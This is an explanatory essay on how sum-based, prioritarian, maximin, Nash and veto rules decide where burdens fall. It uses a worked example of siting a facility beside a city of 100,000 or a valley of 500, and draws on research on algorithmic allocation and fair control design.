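# How headcount-weighted objectives push costs onto sparse and voiceless populations

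## What a headcount-weighted objective does

Governments and companies regularly decide where a hazard goes or who gets something scarce, and they increasingly leave part of the decision to software. Almost any option helps some people and hurts others, so the decision needs a rule for combining effects on different people. The most common rule, which philosophers call utilitarian, is to add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the best total. An objective is headcount-weighted if, as under this rule, a group's interests count in proportion to the number of its members. Such objectives suit many purposes well, but they allow a very heavy burden to fall on a small group if enough other people each gain a little.

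Suppose a facility must go either beside a city of 100,000 people or in a valley where 500 people live. Everyone starts with a well-being of 10, on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

| Site | Residents | Loss per resident | Well-being afterwards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Valley | 500 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 |

The sum rule picks the valley because the total loss there is 4,000 points, compared with 10,000 in the city, even though the loss per person is 80 times larger in the valley. Even if the facility took all 10 points from every valley resident, the total would be 5,000, still half the city's. If the valley had 1,250 residents, the two totals would tie, and with one more the facility would go to the city, although each valley resident would stand to lose the same amount as before. Rules that give extra weight to the badly off,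 or that let the valley refuse, can send the facility to the city instead.

### Objectives, weights and units

An objective is the quantity a decision-maker tries to maximise or minimise, in this case total loss. A weight is the number that multiplies an effect before it enters the objective. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns effects on many individuals into one ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the sum rule's score for an outcome *x* as *w*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ(*x*), where each *w* is one person's lifetime well-being. Every weight in that formula is 1. The city can win without anyone favouring cities, because 100,000 small terms add up to more than 500 large ones. The spread of well-being doesn't affect the score either. In an example from *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a world where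 half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 ranks level with a world where everybody has 0.5.

A controller is an automated system that repeatedly decides who gets a resource or bears a risk. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) says that AI already helps allocate housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and food donations. Das observes that designers took most of their objectives from economics and computer science, usually a sum and occasionally the welfare of the worst-off person or the product of everyone's welfare.

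The repetition matters because a sum of losses takes no account of where people started. Suppose a second facility would take 1 more point from each valley resident or another 0.1 from each city resident, depending on where it is built. The total losses would be 500 and 10,000, so it also goes to the valley, where people are already down to 2. A planning committee might balk at that, but a controller with a fixed objective will make the same choice whenever the valley's total is smaller.

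In working software, where the weights are not simply all set to one, a list of the terms in an objective is a poor guide to whom the controller protects, because the scale of each term matters as much as its presence. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, built a planner that finds a glide path to a runway for a light aircraft without engine power, and tested it in simulation around Washington, D.C. The planner scores possible paths with several weighted terms, including one that rises with the population density under the aircraft. In a batch of 1,000 simulated emergencies meant to test the avoidance of air traffic alone, Tekaslan and Atkins set the population weight to zero, so a path over a suburb scored no worse than the same path over a marsh. They report that even with the population term switched on, air-traffic risk tends to dominate because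 its values are larger, and population affects the search only where traffic risk is negligible.

The unit of aggregation is whatever counts as one term in the objective, such as a person, a household, a place, a grid node or a country. Changing it can reverse a decision even if the weights stay the same. If the two-site objective had one term per place, equal to the average loss there, the comparison would be 0.1 against 8 and the facility would go to the city. If it had one term per household, a family of six would count the same as a person living alone.

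*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) analyses an organ-sharing policy that weights every arriving patient equally, so each region's weight is the rate at which its patients arrive. When two regions have patients of the same type, the total is the same whichever region comes first, so the objective does not determine the order between them. When regions differ in supply and demand, the policy also often fails to give every region a reason to stay in the pool. The objective sums over patients and has no term for a region's interest in taking part.

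Minimising the number of people affected also differs from minimising total harm, because it can ignore how badly each person is affected. If the valley instead has 1,500 people, the total loss there becomes 12,000. The sum rule now places the facility in the city, while a rule that minimises the number affected still places it in the valley.

Lavia, Torija Martinez and Clark (2023), in *Developing a noise soundscape conceptual framework for fair equitable distribution of aircraft*, report that the British government's guidance to the aviation regulator is to limit the total adverse effects of noise on people, rather than the number of people inside a given noise contour (a line on the map joining points of equal noise). The campaign group HACAN nonetheless describes the current design principle as "least people", and in *Fair Flight Paths* it concedes that this may be efficient but calls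 it "hardly fair". Limiting total effects rather than the number of people affected meets only part of that complaint, because a few households under a concentrated flight path would count for more than in a simple tally but could still be outweighed.

### People, money and load

Many objectives that look like headcounts weight something else. Suppose a flood controller must send water to either a crowded district of 20,000 people with $50,000 of property each or an estate of 500 people with $4 million each. The water will destroy a tenth of the property wherever it goes and reduce every flooded person's well-being by the same amount. A controller that minimises property damage floods the district, because the damage there would be $100 million rather than the $200 million on the estate. If it minimises total loss of well-being instead, it floods the estate, because fewer people live there.

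Ranking repairs by electrical load can also give a different order from ranking them by headcount. After a storm, a repair crew might choose between a line that feeds a data centre drawing 50 megawatts, with 40 people on shift, and a line that feeds 5,000 homes drawing 6 megawatts in total. The crew would repair the data centre's line first to restore the most load, but the homes' line first to restore power to the most people.

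Some designers score different harms separately. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026), on routing drones over cities, has one term for the risk of killing people, which depends on population density, and another for the risk to property, which depends mainly on how high the drone flies among tall buildings. With separate terms, a designer can at least see when a route spares buildings by putting people at greater risk, which is much harder once the terms are merged into a single score.

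The difference affects how to read the evidence, because much of the research on hazard siting, flood control and power restoration concerns objectives measured in money, output or load. A finding that cheap land attracts waste plants, for instance, is evidence about money weighting. It would support a claim about headcount weighting only if cheap land and thin settlement went together in the places studied, and in the flood example they do not go together at all.

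### Few people, and people without a voice

A third possible cause is power. The valley may get the facility because few people live there, because little money is at stake there, or because its residents cannot make trouble for anyone. These conditions often occur together in remote places, so a map of facilities in such places is weak evidence of why any one of them was put there. One way to separate the causes is to ask what change would move the facility elsewhere. If the cause is headcount, another 751 residents would move it. If it is money, a rise in land prices would. If it is power, giving residents a right to refuse would be enough, even if population and prices stayed the same.

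Sparse populations and voiceless populations can be different people. Five hundred wealthy landowners with good lawyers are sparse but far from voiceless. A settlement of 100,000 squatters without legal title may have no voice at all, but if the population count includes them, a headcount-weighted objective would protect them rather well.

That proviso points to two separate ways of being voiceless. Some people are counted in the sum but cannot object to the result. The planner has counted the valley's 500 residents and their losses correctly, but the residents still have no means of stopping the decision. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on who may authorise decisions that affect others, points out that a utilitarian objective can select an allocation with a large aggregate benefit and concentrated harm. It argues that weighting people by their stake makes their exposure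 visible, but that no numerical weight can by itself settle questions of rights or compensation.

Others do not appear in the sum at all. Suppose the census missed 300 of the 500 valley residents because they are seasonal workers. The recorded loss drops from 4,000 to 1,600, but the real loss is still 4,000. Better data would correct this error, but it would not help people whom the planner has already counted accurately. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry follows most of the literature in taking "all human persons" as the population of concern, and concedes that leaving out non-human animals is problematic.

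Small groups also tend to disappear in summary figures, even when the data include everyone. In the example, the average loss from the valley site is about 0.04 points across all 100,500 people, although each valley resident loses 8. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar gap in public services, where scarce resources make disparities between groups very sensitive to the groups' relative sizes. Policymakers may accept a scheme because the nominal differences look small to them, while the people affected may experience it quite differently.

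### The case for the sum rule

None of this shows that the sum rule is wrong, and the case for it is stronger than the valley example suggests. The rule counts a point of well-being lost in the city the same as a point lost in the valley. Anyone who wants the facility beside the city has to accept 10,000 points of loss to avoid 4,000, and should explain to the city's residents why their losses should count for less.

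The economist John Harsanyi made this idea more precise. In his version, a person chooses the site without knowing which of the 100,500 people they will turn out to be, with an equal chance of being each. Their expected loss is about 0.1 with the city site and 0.04 with the valley site. A person who cared only about expected well-being would choose the valley, despite a roughly one in 200 chance of living there. Whether people ought to accept that gamble on one another's behalf is a further question, but the choice is hardly callous, because the person making it might be among those who lose 8.

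The argument is strongest when lives are at stake and each neighbour faces the same danger at either site. Suppose an accident would kill one in a hundred of the people living nearby, which means 1,000 deaths beside the city and 5 in the valley. Because the risk to each person is the same, this case lacks the large difference in per-head burden that makes the original example uncomfortable. The sites differ only in the number of people exposed, and it is hard to see what could justify the additional 995 deaths.

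Reactor siting in the United States follows this reasoning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally prefers areas of low population density. Its *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2024) explains that distance from crowded centres reduces potential doses and property damage in a severe accident and makes emergency planning easier. A Federal Register notice gives the usual benchmark as no more than 500 people per square mile out to 20 miles. A circle of that radius could still hold some 630,000 people.

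The preference for thinly settled land is only a by-product of adding up effects, and a sum that includes benefits can favour denser areas instead. In July 2026 the Commission proposed keeping the preference but allowing reactors in denser areas when an assessment comparing "societal risks and societal benefits" justifies it, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Comments closed on 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was still pending in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different measure had become the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order.

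Emergency medicine also tends to favour total benefit. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) cites a description of crisis standards of care as the point at which allocation strategies "focus on the community rather than the individual". Das explains that triage gives treatment to those who will gain most from it, which usually means passing over both the patients who would recover anyway and those too ill to save. Das gives organ waiting lists as a counterexample. They commonly put the sickest first, even where transplanting healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall, because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them.

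Using a sum also has a practical advantage, because one person's welfare changes it only a little. A product of everyone's welfare, or the welfare of the worst-off person, falls to zero as soon as one person has zero, however well everyone else does. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* adopts the sum partly for this reason, since its methods have to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. That is a reasonable engineering reason, but the valley's residents would complain about this same insensitivity to individuals.

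A decision-maker can accept most of this and still refuse to rely on a total alone. The American safety rules for rocket launches, which have applied to every launch licence since March 2026 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*, limit risk to the public in two ways. Under the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, expected casualties among the public as a whole may not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in any launch. For a large population, the collective limit is stricter. Among a million people, it allows an average risk of only one in ten billion each. Below 100 people, the individual limit is stricter. If a flight path exposed only a hamlet of 50 people, each at a risk of two in a million, the launch would just meet the collective limit but would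 still be prohibited because it exceeded the individual limit.

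## Sums, priority weights, worst-off rules and vetoes compared

The launch rules leave the total alone and set a second limit beside it. A prioritarian rule changes the total itself. It still adds one term per person, but it transforms each person's well-being first, so that a point lost by someone badly off lowers the total by more than a point lost by someone comfortable. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes what is perhaps the best-known version, a family of rules with one adjustable number, α, for inequality aversion:

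score = (*w*₁^(1−α) + … + *w*ₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α), or log *w*₁ + … + log *w*ₙ when α = 1

Setting α to 0 gives the plain sum. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a continuum from that sum to maximin as α goes to infinity. Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person is best off. In between, a small gain for someone at 2 counts 5^α times as much as the same gain for someone at 10, which is about 2.2 times at α = 0.5, 5 times at α = 1 and 25 times at α = 2.

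In the siting example, either 100,000 city residents each drop from 10 to 9.9, or 500 valley residents each drop from 10 to 2. The units of loss differ between rows of the table, so losses can be compared only within a row.

| α | Loss if built by the city | Loss if built in the valley | Site chosen | City population at which the sites tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 4,000 | Valley | 40,000 |
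| 0.5 | 3,170 | 1,748 | Valley | 55,000 |
| 1 | 1,005 | 805 | Valley | 80,000 |
| 2 | 101 | 200 | City | 198,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | City | 591,000 |

The city has 200 times as many residents as the valley. One valley resident's loss outweighs the losses of 80 city residents under the sum rule, 110 at α = 0.5, 160 at α = 1 and 396 at α = 2. The chosen site switches from the valley to the city when that number passes 200, at an α of about 1.27.

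Surveys of the public have produced values of α both above and below 1.27. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people in the UK how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels. With the step from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. The median α was 0.48, which would put the facility in the valley. Layard and Oparina suspect that this is too low, because people who said the question made no sense gave answers close to the sum rule. But the groups who understood the question better still had an α of only 0.6 to 0.7. They also report a study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. With a move from 2 to 4 set at 100, a move from 8 to 10 was worth between about 2 and 12. Those figures correspond to α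 values of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, all of which put the facility by the city. Gambles may pick up a dislike of risk as well as of inequality, which would explain some of the gap between the two studies.

A designer could avoid committing to one value of the parameter. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent family and warn that small changes in its parameter can produce very different policies. They propose computing a short list of policies that includes, for every value of the parameter, at least one policy within a chosen fraction of the best achievable score. In a health programme deciding which patients to contact, three policies covered the whole range to within 60 per cent. With only two sites the list is trivial, but a planner could still publish the 1.27 and let people debate whether the parameter should be above or below it.

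### Outvoting a fixed weight

Raising α increases the number of city residents it takes to outweigh one valley resident, but the number stays finite. Each valley resident's loss has a fixed weight and each city resident's loss has a weight above zero, so a large enough city always outweighs the valley. At α = 2, the facility goes back to the valley once the city has more than 198,000 people, even though nobody in either place would lose more than before. Some rules avoid this, but they lack another property that most people would want.

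In practice, a high α can mean that only a very large city population outweighs the smaller group. The tie comes at 7.6 million city residents when α is 5, and at about 10 billion, more than the world's population, when α is 10. But at α = 10, a small gain for someone at 2 counts for nearly ten million times as much as the same gain for someone at 10, and it would be hard to run a health service on that basis.

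The argument also depends on everyone staying above zero. When α is 1 or more, the weighted loss grows without limit as a person's well-being approaches zero, so no city is large enough to justify taking everything from even one valley resident. When α is below 1, the loss is limited, and a large enough city can outweigh it. At α = 0.5, taking all 10 points from all 500 residents would be a weighted loss of 3,162, which is less than the city's gain of 3,170.

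The position of zero therefore matters a great deal, and it is hard to determine. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that this family needs a ratio scale for well-being, which has a true zero, like weight but unlike Celsius temperature. If the zero were moved down by ten points, everybody would start at 20 and the losses would stay the same. At α = 2 the totals would become 25 for the city site and 17 for the valley site, so the facility would go to the valley. The sum rule's result would not change, because it uses only differences.

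Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, rejects the whole family because of this problem. If zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, some people may fall below it, where the formula is either undefined or ranks options perversely. Resetting zero in each decision to the lowest level any option would produce doesn't help. In Nebel's example, two people, Ann and Bob, are equally miserable, and the choice is between helping each of them by 1 unit and helping Bob alone by 3. With α at 0.5 and zero set at their present level, the formula ranks helping both higher. Adding a third option, which would make both of them 100 units worse off and which nobody would take, lowers the zero, and the formula then ranks helping Bob alone higher.

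Under a rule named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, adding the same amount to everyone's well-being never changes a decision. A designer can therefore use it without knowing where zero lies on the well-being scale. The choices do depend on the size of the unit, so the designer still has to specify how much well-being one point represents. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) include the rule among those they test for repeated allocation in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*.

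### Maximin, thresholds and fallbacks

Maximin does not depend on how many people are affected. The worst-off person would be at 9.9 with the city site and at 2 with the valley site, so the facility would go to the city even if a billion people lived there.

Maximin protects the worst-off person, who may not belong to the small group. Suppose one of the 100,000 city residents is already at 1, for reasons unrelated to the facility. Building by the city would take that person to 0.9, while building in the valley would leave them at 1 and everyone in the valley at 2. Maximin now picks the valley, and 500 people lose 8 points each to spare one person a loss of 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of absolute priority "implausibly extreme" when discussing leximin, a refinement that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

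A threshold handles that case better. What philosophers call a sufficientist rule gives losses below some adequate level absolute priority over losses above it. If that level is 5, the valley site would push 500 people well below it, whereas the only loss below 5 at the city site would be a tenth of a point for the one badly off resident. The rule therefore places the facility in the city, however many comfortable residents live there. Its drawback is the sharp cutoff. A trivial loss to someone at 4.9 would outweigh large losses to any number of people at 10, provided those people stayed above 5.

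Another compromise, which *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* attributes to Williams and Cookson, applies maximin until doing so makes the total too much worse, then switches to the sum. For the two sites, choosing the city makes the total 6,000 points worse, and someone would have to decide whether that is too much.

The Nash rule maximises the product of people's gains over a stated fallback, which is the outcome if they reach no agreement. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so with a fallback of zero the rule is the α = 1 row of the table, and it picks the valley. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* notes that some think Nash's axioms and models of rational bargaining justify α = 1 in particular, though it finds the bargaining argument weaker as a general case for fairness.

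The choice of fallback can change which site is chosen. Suppose that without any facility, waste would pile up and everyone would fall to 1. Measured from that fallback, the weighted losses are 1,117 for the city site and 1,099 for the valley site, so the facility still goes to the valley, by a small margin. If everyone would fall only to 1.5, the losses are 1,183 and 1,417, and the facility goes to the city. At a fallback of 2, the valley's residents would gain nothing from the valley site, so its product would be zero and it could not be chosen, however large the city. If the fallback is the present, with everyone at 10, both sites leave somebody worse off than no agreement would, so the rule selects neither.

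### Counting places, and letting them refuse

An objective with one term per place sends the facility to the city. Population doesn't directly affect this result, but the way boundaries are drawn does. If the city council divides the city into 100 wards and each counts as a place, their average losses add up to 10, more than the valley's 8, so the facility goes to the valley. With 80 wards, the two sites would tie. Rural districts could also divide themselves.

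Some machine-learning research counts groups in this way. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats training a predictive model as a bargain among groups, and compares each group's result with the best that a model built for that group alone could achieve. Each group counts once, whatever its size. This helps a small group that is accurately labelled, but not a badly affected minority inside a large group, because its losses are averaged with the results of the rest of the group.

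Unlike these weights, a veto does not depend on the size of anyone's loss. If only the valley can refuse, the facility goes to the city. The valley could refuse even a loss of 0.01 per person, and the city could not override it. If only the city can refuse, the valley gets the facility under every rule above, including maximin.

If both the valley and the city can refuse, the result depends on what happens when nothing is built. Suppose each of the 100,500 people loses 0.05 without the facility, for a total loss of 5,025. The sum rule would rank the valley site best, with a total loss of 4,000, then no facility, then the city site, with 10,000. With two vetoes, nothing is built. This leaves the valley much better off than the valley site would, but it also leaves everyone with a loss that a payment could have avoided. The result also depends on who holds the veto. A majority vote in the valley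 can still impose the site on the one family living beside the fence, while a separate veto for each resident gives 500 people the power to hold out. The effect of real vetoes is an empirical question, since communities with a right to refuse may also use it to bargain.

### Compensation

If well-being could pass from one person to another without loss, the city could fully compensate the valley. Restoring 8 points to each of the valley's 500 residents would take 4,000 points, or 0.04 from each city resident. City residents would end up at 9.96, compared with 9.9 if the facility were next door, and valley residents would be back at 10.

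With that payment, the rules no longer conflict. The valley site now has the smaller total loss at every α, leaves the worst-off person better off, and has the smaller average loss in either place. Valley residents have no remaining loss to object to, though they might well ask for more. The city would still gain by paying up to 0.1 per resident, or 20 points for each person in the valley, so the two sides could negotiate a payment between 8 and 20 points per valley resident.

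The transfer can be inefficient. The city can give up 10,000 points to deliver 4,000, so the deal works as long as at least 40 per cent of what the city gives up reaches the valley as well-being. It fails if no payment can repair the harm, as with a death, or if the money goes to landowners who live elsewhere. Anyone missing from the planner's count will also bear the burden and receive nothing.

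The sum rule selects the valley whether or not anyone pays compensation. A controller that minimises total loss can't improve its score by arranging payments, because under this assumption a transfer doesn't change the total. A prioritarian controller can raise its score by moving points from people near 10 to people at 2, but only if its designers let it make payments as well as choose sites.

### What a designer can compare

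So far the example has assumed that somebody can measure everyone's well-being on one scale. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when this is impossible. The paper is written for control engineers, who build the feedback systems that run power grids, data networks and traffic. Its central result, taken from social choice theory, is that the comparisons a designer can make between people limit the rules the designer may use.

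They start with a cost for each agent under each possible outcome, where an agent may be a person, a household or a whole district. A rule takes those costs and ranks the outcomes. Hall and colleagues ask three things of the ranking:

- If every agent has a lower cost under one outcome than under another, the ranking must put it higher (the Pareto principle).
- The order of two outcomes must depend only on the costs of those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
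- Tiny errors in the costs must not overturn a clear ranking (continuity).

Popular measures break these mild-sounding conditions. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is lower when two agents bear costs of 3 and 3 than when they bear 1 and 2, so a controller that minimised it would choose the outcome that is worse for both. Dividing each agent's cost by the range of that agent's possible costs, a common way to put people on an equal footing, breaks independence. Hall and colleagues give a case where two outcomes tie until the costs change for a third outcome that neither agent had reason to consider.

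If there are at least three possible outcomes, then by a theorem any ranking that meets all three conditions comes from a single continuous function of the agents' costs. To find out which function, Hall and colleagues ask which changes of scale would leave the designer's knowledge intact. A rule should not change its decision when the figures change only in an arbitrary respect, just as a thermostat should not heat a room differently because its display is in Fahrenheit. They distinguish four cases.

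| What the designer can compare between agents | Rule that remains | Site chosen in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Only who is worse off | Maximin | City |
| Nothing, though each agent's own gains have sizes | Nash, with a fallback | Depends on the fallback |
| The sizes of gains and losses | Sum, possibly weighted | Valley, with equal weights |
| Both levels and sizes | Average cost plus a term for inequality | Depends on the inequality term |

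A designer who knows only how agents rank from worst-off to best-off could also choose to minimise the burden on the median agent, or even on the best-off one. Maximin follows if we add the requirement that transfers from better-off to worse-off agents never make things worse.

When the designer cannot make any comparisons between agents, the conditions allow only dictatorships, in which one agent's costs determine the ranking. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) reports the same impossibility. Relaxing independence just enough to let the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark avoids this result and leads to the Nash rule. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) explains that the designer can then trade people off without comparing them with each other, because each person's improvement is compared with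 that person's own benchmark.

In the last case, the designer may add to the average cost a fraction γ of the gap between the worst-off agent's cost and the average. For the two sites, a γ above just 0.0075 sends the facility to the city. Above 0.0125, no city is large enough to return it to the valley, because the average loss cannot exceed 0.1 however many people share it. That avoids the trouble with a fixed α but violates what the Stanford entry calls separability, the condition that people unaffected by a decision should not change it. With γ at 0.005, the facility goes to the valley. If the planner then includes another 200,000 people who live far from either site, the averages shrink but the worst-off person's loss does not, so the facility moves to the city.

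The table includes only the special cases of the α family because the full family requires a common zero as well as a common scale, which is more than even the last row provides.

Hall and colleagues illustrate the method with households that sell solar power to the grid. When the lines cannot carry it all, the operator has to limit how much some households feed in, which is called curtailment. If a lost kilowatt costs every household the same, as it might with identical roofs on the same tariff, the operator can compare losses and should minimise total curtailment. If the cost per kilowatt differs between households and the operator cannot check it, the Nash rule applies, with complete curtailment as the benchmark, and no household loses everything. If the operator can tell only who is worse affected, it should minimise the largest cut.

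The choice of rule matters most to people whose location makes their power take up more of the network's capacity. Suppose a line has 15 kilowatts of spare capacity and two roofs can each produce 10, but each kilowatt from the remote roof takes up twice as much of that capacity as a kilowatt from the other.

| Rule | Near roof sells | Remote roof sells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total cut | 10 kW | 2.5 kW | 12.5 kW |
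| Nash | 7.5 kW | 3.75 kW | 11.25 kW |
| Smallest largest cut | 5 kW | 5 kW | 10 kW |

The remote household does badly under the sum rule because its power is expensive to carry. Headcount plays no part, since there is one household at each end.

Headcount can re-enter through the weights. Both the weighted sum and the Nash rule allow a different weight for each agent, and the possible grounds Hall and colleagues list for these weights include ownership, priority and the number of individuals an agent represents. Suppose the two agents are the city and the valley, each with its residents' average well-being as its utility and a fallback of zero. With equal weights, the Nash products are 99 for the city site and 20 for the valley site, so the facility goes to the city. If each agent's exponent is its population, the calculation is the same as in the α = 1 row, and the facility goes to the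 valley. The choice switches to the valley once the city's weight is about 160 times the valley's. An engineer might set these weights in a configuration file, and they would determine the site just as the choice between Nash and the sum does.

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) say in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that designers often assume full comparability without realising it. They connect plain sums with unintended effects such as disproportionately long waits for ride-hailing customers in remote areas. That is a fair warning, but the theorem alone cannot settle which rule to use. Shilov and colleagues allow that the level of comparability may be "a deliberate decision guided by politics", in which case the designer is choosing a view of fairness, not just reporting what the data can support.

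The siting example shows that relying on ignorance alone would be odd. A planner who knows only that the valley's residents would end up worse off builds by the city. If the planner then learns the size of everyone's losses, but not how well off anyone was beforehand, the admissible rule becomes a sum and the facility moves to the valley. The residents would have done better if nobody had measured their losses. If they have a claim to protection, it should still hold when measurement improves, so it needs to rest on an argument about priority or rights.

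### Ten decisions instead of one

If the burden is split into ten equal parts and the choice is repeated for each part, every round imposes a burden of 0.01 on each city resident or 0.8 on each valley resident. The total is 1,000 for the city and 400 for the valley in every round, so the sum rule sends all ten parts to the valley.

If the log rule (α = 1) applies to accumulated well-being, it assigns the first seven rounds to the valley and the last three to the city. In the first round, the weighted loss would be 42 in the valley and 100 in the city. Each further round hurts the valley more because its residents have less left, and by the eighth the loss would be 100.3 in the valley and 100.05 in the city.

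| Rule | Site for one large decision | Rounds in the valley, out of ten | Valley resident's final well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Valley | 10 | 2 |
| α = 1 | Valley | 7 | 4.4 |
| α = 2 | City | 5 | 6 |
| Maximin | City | 0 | 10 |

Splitting the burden helps the valley at α = 1 but hurts it at α = 2, where a single large facility would have gone to the city. Both results depend on the controller tracking losses from earlier rounds. If it treated everyone as starting from 10 in each round, the comparison under the log rule would be 42 against 100 in all ten rounds, and the valley would bear the whole burden.

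Hall and colleagues call these two approaches welfare "over time" and "at every time", and show that they can conflict. In their example, a controller assigns a task twice. Each time, it can give the task to one of two agents, who then bears a burden of 10, or split it, which gives each a burden of 8. A controller that minimises the larger burden at each stage splits the task both times, leaving each agent with a total of 16. Taking turns would leave each with 10. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general result of this kind. When all the participants are alike, a controller can satisfy a wide class of fairness measures by maximising the ordinary total with a policy that favours no participant, so fairness does not reduce the total. This result does not help the valley, because its residents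 and the city's lose different amounts when their turn comes.

The period over which the rule counts well-being can also change the outcome. The Stanford entry uses lifetime well-being. Suppose the facility stands for eight years of an eighty-year life, and lifetime well-being is the average over all eighty years. Each valley resident then drops from 10 to 9.2 and each city resident to 9.99. At α = 2 the losses are 4.3 for the valley and 10 for the city, so the rule now places the facility in the valley, whereas it protected the valley's residents when it counted only the years with the facility. Averaging a short, severe burden over a lifetime makes the people who bear it look only slightly worse off than others, so priority weights have little effect.

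Chance raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a hazard will lower the well-being of 500 people by 8 points each, and it can fall either on the valley's residents or on 500 people drawn at random from the city. Either way 500 people end up at 2, so a rule that adds up weighted outcomes ranks the two options equally. A rule that applies the weights to each person's expected well-being ranks the random draw higher. At α = 1, it gives a loss of 401 for the draw and 805 for the valley. The Stanford entry shows that any prioritarian rule that respects what is better for each person in expectation will sometimes reject an option that would turn out better in every possible state of the world.

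When there are fewer resources than people, somebody gets nothing in each round, so a product or minimum of the actual results would be zero whatever the controller did. Pardeshi and colleagues therefore use expected well-being. Averages over many rounds are more informative, provided the rounds even out.

Hall and colleagues tested that proviso in a simulation of spare buses shared between a city and a suburb over a week. Applying maximin to expected results nearly equalised the two zones' benefits in a typical week but left a large gap when the city was busy every day. A controller that tracked past benefits and compensated for them did much better in both cases. Because the simulation measured each zone's benefit as the total waiting time its travellers saved, equalising the zones gave each traveller in the less busy suburb a larger saving than each traveller in the city.

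Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then plan again, which makes it harder to compensate people later for early losses. In a simulated power grid, Hall and colleagues found that the maximin plan gave one household no grid energy in the first steps and made up for it later. They warn that the household might never get any, because the controller replans before it reaches the later steps. When they limited the capacity of one line, the maximin plan spread the burden across all the consumers, but in operation the household with the largest load behind that line did even worse than under the sum rule. Total costs were 13 per cent higher with maximin than with the sum rule, and 4 per cent higher with Nash.

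## Whether small losses to many can outweigh a large loss to a few

With any fixed α, a large enough city can outweigh the valley. Maximin prevents that, but it would also take almost everything from the city to spare the valley a trivial loss. A natural compromise would not let tiny gains to any number of better-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off, but would still let large gains to many outweigh a small loss to one. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, prove that this compromise is incompatible with replication invariance, the condition that copying every person the same number of times should not change which option is better. Under that condition, the first part of the compromise leads to maximin.

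### From limited protection to maximin

A later version by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, makes the conflict easier to follow. It uses four conditions, given here with simplified names:

- Replication invariance: a rule that ranks (4, 4) above (1, 6) must also rank (4, 4, 4, 4) above (1, 6, 1, 6), and likewise for any larger number of copies.
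- Acyclicity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then C is not better than A. The same goes for longer chains.
- Limited priority: for any gain to one of the worst-off people, there is a loss so small that imposing it on every one of the best-off people is worth it, however many of them there are.
- Limited aggregation: if one person's loss is small enough and everyone else's gain is large enough, the change is an improvement.

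Replication invariance is the least familiar of these, but it is hard to reject. If a planner should build beside the city in one region, and a second region is exactly like the first, the planner should presumably build beside the city in both.

Suppose one person is at 0 and four others are at 200. Raising the first person to 3 would lower the other four to 100. Suppose limited aggregation rules this out because four people would each lose 100 so that one could gain 3. Suppose also that limited priority allows a gain of 3 for someone below 10 when each person above 80 loses only 1 point.

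Copying the group 100 times gives 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose we raise one of the hundred to 3 and take 1 point from each of the 400. Limited priority counts this as an improvement. If we repeat this for each of the other badly off people, then after 100 steps all the badly off people are at 3 and the other 400 are at 100. Every step was an improvement, so by acyclicity the starting point cannot be better than the end. But the start and end are 100 copies of the original two options, and replication invariance requires the start to be better, so the four conditions contradict one another.

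Someone who keeps limited priority therefore has to accept the original trade, which gives one person 3 points and takes 100 from each of four others. With higher starting levels and 1,000 copies, the same steps would take 1,000 points from each. Smaller gains only require smaller steps and more copies, so a principle meant to protect against trivial losses ends up justifying losses of any size.

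The siting example has the same structure. A loss of 0.1 points is tiny if a city resident bears it once. But if each of the valley's 500 residents could separately claim 0.1 points from everybody in the city, the claims would come to 50 points per city resident, and each has only 10.

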